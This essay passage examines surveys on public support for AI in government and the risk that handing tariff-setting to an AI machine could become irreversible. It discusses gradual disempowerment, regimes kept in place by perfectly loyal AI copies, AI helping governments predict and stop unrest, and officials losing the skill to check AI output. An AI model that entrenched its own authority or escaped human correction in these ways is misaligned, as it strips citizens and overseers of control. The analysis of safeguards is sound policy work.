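Surveys by IE University in Spain seem to show much more enthusiasm. *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that in 2019 a quarter of people in eight European countries preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots.

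The researchers had changed the question, so support probably did not double in two years. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that they asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of MPs and giving those seats to an AI. Someone who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. The proposal also kept human MPs in the other seats, so a person could support it without wanting AI to rule.

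The overall figure of 51% for Europe combined countries with very different views. In Britain 69% opposed the idea, as did 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI* (Lechterman, 2023) reports that outside Europe, 40% of Americans and 75% of Chinese participants supported it. For a treaty that included both Britain and China, the average of their opinions could not count as acceptance by both.

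The political scientist Pascal König criticised the 2021 question for asking about AI and the size of parliament together. He asked more direct questions in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics* (König, 2022), which surveyed 1,115 people in Germany about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to making decisions in place of politicians. Only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the scale. About 10% of participants were at or above the midpoint for replacing politicians, whereas about 45% of Germans had supported IE University's proposal.

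A more recent survey also found strong resistance. For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024 whether they would support AI that helps MPs make better decisions, and whether they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Nearly four in five British participants outright rejected AI taking decisions for politicians, and almost half rejected even AI that helps MPs. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI taking the decisions was 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan, while average support for AI that helps was 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan. The word "robots" may have put some people off, but it was in the question in both countries.

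*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), by the same researchers, reports that people in both countries are relatively open to AI for routine administrative tasks. A 2024 IE University survey found that 77% of Europeans supported using AI to manage city traffic, although 34% of young Europeans would also trust an AI app to vote for them, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”*.

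IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), which surveyed 3,010 adults in ten countries in October 2025, reports that 90.3% would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. The survey did not repeat IE University's earlier question about MPs, and choosing a boss differs from choosing a government. But respondents rejected an AI boss even when asked to imagine a flawless one, just as most participants in Global Dialogues rejected AI when they assumed it was more accurate. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when. It would be unwise to infer a trend from surveys as different as these.

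### Does distrust of politicians explain it?

Lechterman thinks the 2021 figures reflect dissatisfaction with existing institutions as well as excitement about new technology. Later surveys also point to dissatisfaction. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In its *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement that AI could make better decisions than representatives rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. In the 2026 round, nearly half of participants said that one of the main obstacles to having a say was that their view would change nothing.

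There is little evidence that people want to be governed by AI because they distrust their government. Pickering and colleagues found that people in Japan who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI make decisions. In Britain, people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of AI that helps MPs, but trust had no clear link with support for replacing MPs. König found that Germans who were less satisfied with how their democracy worked were somewhat more open to replacing politicians with AI, but his evidence for any wider link with political discontent was weak.

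Distrust may therefore explain why people rate AI above politicians, but it doesn't explain much of the support for putting AI in office. One possible reason is that governments would have to buy and run the machine, and a person who thinks ministers are incompetent or corrupt has little reason to expect them to do this well. The companies likely to supply a tariff machine aren't widely trusted either. In the 2025 index, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

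### What people want from democracy

König also asked participants how democracy ought to work, and compared their answers with their support for AI that takes decisions instead of politicians.

| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for replacing politicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing views and constant challenges to those in power | Lower |
| Populist | Politicians who carry out the people's one true will | Lower |
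| Majoritarian | Politicians who give people whatever they currently want | Higher |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians whom everyone leaves to get on with governing | Higher |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best policy | No clear link |

The last row is surprising, because philosophers often treat rule by AI as a kind of technocracy. König suggests that people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts. If so, a voter who would let economists set tariffs might object to letting a machine do it.

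Majoritarians seem to have more in common with the machine's supporters. If politics is only about giving people what they want, a system that tracked their wishes closely would do a politician's job. People who value argument and opposition would think something was missing. They might object less if the machine's formula were published and people had a real right to appeal its decisions, though König did not test this.

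His results are correlations from one country, and everything he measured explained only about 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians. The link with liberal democracy also lost statistical significance when he combined all six uses of AI into one score. People's ideas of democracy made hardly any difference to their support for AI that handles paperwork or advises politicians. Their general optimism about AI mattered most.

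### The same budget, decided in three ways

The European Union's budget is closer to the tariff case, because it involves an international body whose choices affect many countries. In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 people in Germany a short text about how the EU divides its annual budget, with a chart of the spending. Everyone saw the same chart, but some participants read that EU politicians made the decision, some that an AI made it alone, and some that an AI proposed the budget and politicians passed it.

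Participants then rated three kinds of perceived legitimacy on a five-point scale. Input legitimacy was how much citizens like them could influence the decision. Throughput legitimacy was whether the process was fair and appropriate. Output legitimacy was whether the budget would achieve its goals and whether participants accepted it. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for decisions made by politicians alone.

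| What participants rated | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| Achieving the budget's goals (output) | No clear difference | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the decision (output) | No clear difference | −0.35 |

Participants gave the politicians only 1.90 out of 5 for citizens' influence, and they rated the AI even lower. Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to score higher on achieving the budget's goals, but it scored lower, even though the budget was identical. People might likewise give a machine that set tariffs less credit than ministers for the same results.

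The hybrid arrangement did about as well as politicians alone on everything except influence. This is useful for anyone who wants the public to accept tariffs set by AI, but slightly worrying, because participants knew only that politicians had passed the AI's budget, not whether they could tell a good proposal from a bad one. People might be just as reassured by a minister who signs eight thousand tariff rates without understanding them as by one who checks them.

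Starke and Lünich drew their participants from a panel of volunteers, who were better educated than the German public, and ran the study before chatbots were in common use. The texts described the AI as using all available data to get the best results, without defining "best". People might react differently to a formula they could read and that their parliament had approved.

### More trust, less control

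People might accept AI in government if it improved public services. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in Britain, who read descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare and bail. Some descriptions featured human officials, and others an AI that did routine work with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but also warned that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

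Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 7. But it also increased people's feeling that they were losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.5. Each of the warnings lowered trust below its level for human officials and raised the feeling of lost control to about 5.4. Roughly two-thirds of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

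Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI because it works, uses it more widely, and loses public support as people learn what they have given up. In the tariff case, cheaper food might at first make people trust the treaty body more, even as they increasingly felt that nobody they elected was in charge.

One of the two questions about trust asked whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read about AI's efficiency, so the question's wording may account for some of the increase in trust. Participants were not given a similar warning about human officials, who can also be opaque and hard to challenge, so we don't know which people would prefer after hearing about the faults of both. The experiment was also about administering existing rules, and the Global Dialogues figures suggest that people would be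 warier of AI that makes the rules.

### Acceptance and the right to rule

None of these researchers asked about an AI that sets tariffs. König notes that people generally trust AI more with technical tasks. Setting tariffs looks technical until the rates cause visible harm, such as the closure of a mill.

Even a perfect survey on tariffs would measure only perceived legitimacy, and people can accept a ruler who has no right to rule. For example, a government that controls the newspapers can become very popular. People can also reject a rightful authority. A town might refuse to recognise a court because it protected an unpopular minority, but the court would still have authority over the town.

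Acceptance is still relevant to the right to rule when people understand what they are accepting and could refuse it. Buchanan and Keohane, for example, count the continuing consent of democracies in an institution's favour. But a survey answer is weak consent, because it binds nobody and the respondent hasn't lived under machine rule or heard the arguments against it. A refusal in a survey also doesn't predict what people will do once a machine is running. Most respondents say they want to decide for themselves, yet few of the people who sent AI delegates to Habermolt ever corrected one.

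The reasons people give may therefore matter more than the percentages. A good track record could reassure people who reject AI decisions because they expect arithmetic errors, but more accurate forecasts would not persuade those who believe that the people who live with a decision should make it.

If people didn't accept the machine, it might also be unable to govern, even if it had the right to. A trade treaty has no police force, so it depends on governments to apply the rates, customs officers to collect the duties and importers to declare their goods honestly. If voters in one country hated the machine, a party could win an election by promising to ignore its decisions. That country's trading partners would then have less reason to keep their own tariffs low, and the machine's forecasts would start to be wrong, because they assumed that everyone would comply.

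## Could decisions handed to machines be taken back?

A party that won an election by promising to ignore the tariff machine would have to set its country's tariffs some other way. If the trade ministry still had its economists and negotiators, this might take a few months. If the ministry had let them go twenty years earlier, the new government might have to break its promise. Technocratic lock-in is a state in which people can no longer change expert or machine decision-making, or the values built into it, without intolerable losses.

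### What could become fixed

In the tariff case, the members could lose the ability to do without the machine, to replace the people who run it, or to change the values in its formula. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a city depends completely on its water pipes but can usually replace the company that manages them. A constitution can hold values in place for centuries without any machinery.

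The members could test how much they depend on the machine by switching it off for three months and having their own officials revise a few hundred tariffs. If goods kept crossing borders and the officials could defend the new rates, the members would be using the machine by choice. They could test the operator's power by asking whether another organisation could take over within a year against the operator's wishes. That would require copies of the program and data that the operator does not control.

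A value judgement built into the formula can be taken back if the formula would change when people changed their minds. Suppose most people in the member countries came to believe that a lost job should count for twice as much. An engineer could alter the number in a minute, but if one government could block the change for ever, the old weight would be locked in. The treaty would then fail Buchanan and Keohane's condition that outsiders must be able to challenge an institution's goals.

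*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence alone is not enough. But people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. If ministers would not know how to govern without the machine, a clause that lets them switch it off does little to show that they could resume making decisions themselves.

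### How a trial becomes permanent

Decisions handed to machines could become hard to take back without anyone planning it. Officials might lose their skills first, and the loss can begin before the machine takes over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when people and firms stop investing in abilities they expect AI to replace. A student who thinks a machine will soon set all tariffs has little reason to spend years learning trade policy.

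Britain's trade policy is a precedent that did not involve AI. From 1973, European institutions in Brussels negotiated Britain's trade deals and set its tariffs. When the British voted to leave the European Union in 2016, their government had very few experienced trade negotiators, and it hired a former New Zealand trade diplomat as its chief adviser on negotiations. Britain began to charge its own tariffs in January 2021. So a country can recover the skill to run its own trade policy within five years, but Britain could hire people from countries that had kept that skill. If every country had relied on the same machine, there would have been far fewer people to hire.

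Firms and governments also adapt to the machine's decisions. Suppose it lowers the tariff on imported ore, so a steel company builds a mill beside a port. Banks lend the company money, workers buy houses nearby, and the town borrows to build a school. Ten years later, all of them would have good reasons to oppose a return to the old tariff, including people who never wanted the machine to decide.

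Human review starts to look wasteful. If the machine updates its rates every week and ministers take six weeks to check them, an accountant can calculate what the delay costs importers. It is much harder to put a figure on the errors ministers might catch, or on the value of keeping officials who know how to catch them. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions respond by bypassing their human reviewers, which makes the reviewers less capable and the next bypass easier to justify. Once the reviewers' skills fall below some threshold, rebuilding them would cost more than any institution would willingly pay.

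In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have procedures for contesting decisions. These numbers depend on how Sahoo set up the simulation and don't show when real institutions might reach the threshold. The argument about costs is more convincing than the timeline, because budget cuts often fall on work whose benefits are hard to see.

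Limiting the machine to advice would help, but perhaps not enough. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model of how someone could lose control to an AI that only gives advice. Ministers who had followed good advice for fifteen years might no longer be able to recognise bad advice.

Competition adds to the pressure, as in Dean Ball's example of the company whose human managers only slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to feel it in defence, regulation and economic policy. The tariff treaty could remove some of this pressure by making every member wait the same six weeks for human review, but it could not impose the delay on non-members.

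### Governments that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues have a broader worry about governments' dependence on their citizens. Governments still need people, much as kings needed their subjects' taxes and soldiers, and even dictators need police officers who will obey them. This gives rulers a reason to listen to people even without elections. In South Korea and Taiwan, as they describe it, authoritarian governments invested in schools and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies about two generations later.

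At present, a government that lets a steel town collapse loses tax revenue and may face strikes. If AI systems did most of the work, the companies that owned them would pay most of the taxes and there would be few workers to go on strike, so a government could neglect its citizens and lose little.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their people's work. People who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. A state income for everyone could replace lost wages, but it would not solve the problem, because it would make citizens depend on a government that still had little need of them.

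The comparison with oil is suggestive, but Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners are also a problem for the argument. They do little paid work and would make poor soldiers, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still need everyone else's cooperation. That may be right, but it is untested, because no government has yet been able to manage with hardly anyone's cooperation.

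Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. The scenario describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and changed how others used them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. The mere expectation of powerful AI could provoke a major political conflict long before anyone lost control.

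This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but it is less reassuring because resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it early, and point out that companies made rich by AI could spend money to change laws and public opinion. A machine that only set tariffs would do little to weaken resistance. It would be much more dangerous in a country that had also automated its workforce and police.

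### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur showed how a group can get stuck with a choice even when each member acts sensibly. In his model, from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), people choose in turn between two technologies, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Economists call this increasing returns.

To adapt the model to tariffs, suppose governments choose one at a time, in random order, whether to join the machine or keep negotiating. Half naturally prefer the machine and half prefer negotiating. The machine is more useful when it covers more countries, and negotiating is more useful when there are more countries to negotiate with. The table gives the value of each choice.

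| Type of government | Value of joining the machine | Value of negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the machine | 10, plus 2 for each country already in it | 5, plus 2 for each country already negotiating |
| Prefers negotiating | 5, plus 2 for each country already in it | 10, plus 2 for each country already negotiating |

If the first three governments happen to prefer the machine, all three join it. The fourth prefers to negotiate, but negotiating is worth 10 to it and the machine is now worth 5 + 6 = 11, so it joins too, as does every government after it. If the first three had preferred negotiating, everyone would have negotiated. In general, once one method leads by three countries, every later government chooses it. With these numbers, it takes nine choices on average to reach that lead.

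A small incentive will not reverse the result. Once twenty countries have chosen the machine and none negotiates, even a government that would rather negotiate gets 45 from the machine and only 10 from negotiating. A bonus of 5 for negotiating would change nothing, because it would have to exceed 35 to start attracting such governments. If enough of them then took it, everyone might end up negotiating. Arthur notes that this makes it very hard to keep two such methods in balance by subsidising the one that is behind.

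The winner can also be the worse option. Suppose governments choose between two machines, one after another. The first machine is worth 10 and gains 1 with each user, while the second is worth 8 and would gain 3. Every government chooses the first, because the second has no users and is still worth only 8. The tenth government gets a value of 19, but it would have got 35 if everyone had chosen the second machine. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can strengthen lock-in, since governments might choose a machine just because they expect others to.

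Arthur's 1983 model simplifies a great deal by assuming that people choose once and never reconsider, that they know exactly what each option is worth to them, and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. If the benefits of extra users eventually level off, the two technologies can coexist. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, but other economists have disputed how much worse it is than the alternatives.

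Unlike real governments, people in the model also cannot agree to switch together. Arthur introduces the problem with the choice between driving on the left and on the right. Sweden drove on the left until one morning in September 1967, when the whole country switched to the right. The change was expensive and took years to prepare, but one government had the authority to order it.

### Delegating without checking

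*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies Arthur's idea to people who hand tasks to AI and don't check the results. Checking takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose two trade ministries use the same machine. If both check its rates, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 2. If only one checks, it gains 1 and the other gains 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ministry does better by not checking, whatever the other does, and so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

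Hila also changes Arthur's formula so that results can get worse as more people delegate:

benefit to each user = quality of results ÷ effort + r × number of users

Here *r* measures how much a user gains from doing what others do. Quality falls beyond some number of users, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. Suppose the effort is 4 and *r* is 1. With 10 users and a quality of 80, each user gets 20 + 10 = 30. With 50 users and a quality of 40, each gets 10 + 50 = 60. Each user therefore has more reason to stay, even though the quality has halved.

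Hila describes two better outcomes. A lasting minority of users may keep checking the machine's results, or institutions may impose rules, such as audits and a requirement to show where results came from. Even full delegation could break down if errors became bad enough. In the tariff case, the treaty could pay some ministries to check the machine on behalf of all members.

My numbers are invented, and neither Arthur's model nor Hila's includes data on governments using AI. Such models show that lock-in could follow from reasonable choices, and they suggest what to watch for, such as benefits that grow with the number of users, but we can't use them to estimate how likely lock-in is.

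### Freezing a moral mistake

Suppose the British Parliament had written a permanent formula for sugar tariffs in 1780. It would probably have counted the profits of Caribbean planters and the price of sugar in London, but it would have given no weight to the enslaved people who cut the cane. Most of the people who wrote it would have seen nothing wrong with that, and a machine that followed the formula perfectly would still favor the planters.

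Our own formula might contain a mistake that seems just as obvious to later generations, such as giving too little weight to foreign workers, people not yet born or animals. Nobody can correct such a mistake before discovering it, so the members need to be able to change the formula later.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a gentler way for values to get stuck. In their simulation, everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a record of its user's values. When conditions change, experience moves people towards values that suit the new conditions, but the assistant draws them back towards the values on record, which are always somewhat out of date.

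In a simplified version, a person's values start at 0 and new conditions call for 1. At each step, experience moves the person a tenth of the remaining distance. Without an assistant, they cover about two-thirds of the distance in ten steps. If an assistant also pulls them three-tenths of the way back towards its record of their values at each step, and the record moves a tenth of the way towards their current values, they cover only about a third. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people change.

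The model assumes that some set of values suits each situation best. This makes adaptation easier to study, but it is not a theory of morality, and people should sometimes resist what their circumstances reward. Still, a tariff machine could have a similar effect if people came to see whatever it had always done as normal.

### Values that last for thousands of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do practically any mental work people can, would make it possible to store a detailed set of values without error. Institutions run by such AI could then pursue those values for millions of years.

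*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime that relied on AI could last without ever having to win over a new generation of officials. Religions and constitutions have lasted partly because people can copy their texts exactly, but each generation of priests, judges and soldiers reads the texts differently or stops caring about them. A regime that relied on AI could store a copy of a perfectly loyal system and keep replacing its workers with fresh copies.

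Treaties could last in the same way. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce an agreement between them, and design the systems to keep enforcing it even if both countries came to regret it. A world government would make the problem worse, because it would have no foreign rivals to overthrow it or to show its people another way to live. If AI enforced its constitution, whatever its founders wrote could last for an extremely long time.

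This argument shows that AI could remove some of the usual causes of political change, but someone would still have to want a permanent regime and succeed in setting one up. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that he is not very confident such events will occur. A stored formula would also need interpretation, because a rule about steelworkers, for example, has no clear meaning once nobody works in steel.

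Attempts to prevent lock-in can also be dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill's remedy would require a central power strong enough to temporarily halt change and limit competition between values. People might find it hard to take that power back.

AI could also help people discover their moral mistakes sooner. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that a superintelligent system could examine and revise moral theories in ways people cannot, because we reflect only occasionally and often don't know what shapes our judgments. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that AI could act as a mirror that helps people reflect, but acknowledges that systems trained on human moral decisions may repeat our present biases.

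I expect even fairly ordinary AI to speed up moral learning, for example by showing ministers which groups a formula had ignored. That is a reason to keep the formula open to change, since such discoveries are useless if nobody can act on them. Letting the machine rewrite the formula would be a poor solution. *Meta-ethics and AI* predicts that the ethics of a superintelligence would diverge from ours, perhaps until we could not understand it. If that happened, we could not tell whether the machine had corrected a mistake or made a new one.

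### Rules that people already find hard to change

Human laws can also lock in decisions. The American Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment that would lift this restriction sooner. The clause protected a terrible wrong, but only until 1808, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. Slavery itself had no end date, and Americans abolished it only after a civil war.

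The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set limits of 3% of national income for a government's annual deficit and 60% for its debt, and the countries that use the euro have had trouble changing them. Guy Abeille, a former French budget official, has said that he and a colleague came up with the 3% figure in less than an hour in 1981, for use in French politics. European governments have rewritten the surrounding rules several times, most recently in 2024, but both numbers remain.

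Governments have not always obeyed the EU's deficit rules. When France and Germany exceeded the deficit limit in the early 2000s, the finance ministers suspended the penalty procedure. Greece had much less room to resist when it needed emergency loans in 2010. A tariff machine would have treated all three countries alike, which would have been fairer, but nobody could have relaxed a foolish rule.

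Some investment treaties bind governments even after they leave. Italy withdrew from the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but a survival clause protected existing investments for another twenty years. The British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim the following year, after Italy had refused it permission to drill offshore. Arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million in 2022. Another panel annulled the award in 2025, after Italy had spent years defending itself.

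Courts and officials can soften such rules by reinterpreting them. American judges, for example, now read eighteenth-century phrases in ways that would have surprised the people who wrote them. A machine that applied its formula literally could not do this. But engineers could replace a tariff formula in an afternoon if its owners agreed, while changing how judges interpret a rule takes longer. A machine could therefore make the rules more or less rigid than they are now, depending on who has to agree to a change.

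### Why make binding commitments at all?

The machine would lose much of its value if the members could change every rate whenever they liked. A steel mill that cost $900 million to build and earned $100 million a year would take nine years to repay its cost, and nobody would build it if the next election could destroy the demand for its steel. Governments that fear one another's tariffs have the same problem. A promise to leave rates to the machine works for the same reason as a promise to leave monetary policy to an independent central bank, which is that the people who made it cannot easily break it.

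Binding rules can also protect people who would lose an ordinary vote. A small country might join the treaty only if the large members could not rewrite the formula against it the following year. Most people would want some rules, such as a ban on torture, to be very hard to repeal.

So the members need to decide what to bind and for how long. It is reasonable to stop a minister from raising a tariff to win next month's election, but much harder to justify stopping voters from changing the formula thirty years from now if they have come to think it unjust. To address both concerns, a treaty could fix individual rates for several years and let the members reopen the formula at regular intervals.

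### Safeguards, and how they could fail

Sætra defended rule by AI on the condition that it had backup systems. The tariff treaty could require more than that, though each safeguard has a weakness.

The simplest way to make decisions reversible is to give the machine's authority an expiry date. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* includes explicitly temporary commitments among its ways to keep options open. The machine's authority might end after ten years unless the members' parliaments renewed it. Renewal could easily become a formality, though, especially if nobody had prepared an alternative and letting the authority lapse would cause chaos at the ports. If renewal required everyone's consent, one government could end an arrangement that all the others wanted, as happened in March 2026 to the WTO agreement on duties for electronic transmissions. The treaty should therefore specify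 what happens when the machine's authority expires. For example, the members could keep its last rates for two years while they negotiated new ones.

An expiry date would also discourage investors in the machine's final years, since a mill that needs nine years to repay its cost is a risky investment when only four remain. The members could guarantee existing rates beyond the expiry date, but that guarantee would itself be a survival clause.

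Ministers could also practise overriding the machine. Each year they might have to set 200 of the 8,000 tariffs themselves, chosen by lottery. Sahoo argues for something similar, on the grounds that people who never deliberate lose the ability to do it. The practice would be worthless if ministers copied the machine's rates or asked a chatbot what to choose, and harmful if they used it to reward their donors. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. The treaty body could publish how often ministers departed from the machine's rates and why. If they never did so in ten years, it would be wise to find out whether the rates were excellent or ministers had stopped checking them.

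If the treaty body ran several rival models, it could also more easily replace one that failed. But the teams behind the models might use the same customs data and learn from the same textbooks, in which case they would make the same mistakes. If Arthur's model applies here, the team whose rates took effect would also learn more from experience and attract more money, until the others existed only on paper. The members could reduce this risk by sharing all the data and letting the teams take turns setting the rates. They would still need people who could judge disagreements between the teams.

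That is a reason to keep human staff, but employing them is not enough. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could erode their skills. Trade officials who spent their careers watching a screen would face the same risk, and the best of them would probably leave. The 200 tariffs set by ministers each year would give them real work. Sahoo would also require a large majority to cut the budgets of such offices. However, staff in a protected office can become lazy, and small countries could hardly afford an office each, so they might do better to share one with their neighbours.

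Finally, any member should be able to leave. The risk of losing members would give the treaty body a reason to listen to them, and a country that left would show the others how well it could manage alone. Britain's departure from the EU shows that a country can take back control of its tariffs after more than four decades, but also that leaving can be costly. Britain's official forecaster estimated that leaving would eventually make the economy about 4% less productive than if it had stayed, although leaving the EU involved far more than tariffs.

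A right to leave the treaty would help poor countries least, because quitting would be as impractical for them as staying out of the WTO, and would become harder as more countries joined. The largest member could win changes to the formula just by threatening to leave. Only governments could exercise the right, so a steelworker who thought the formula unjust would first have to persuade a majority at home to support leaving.
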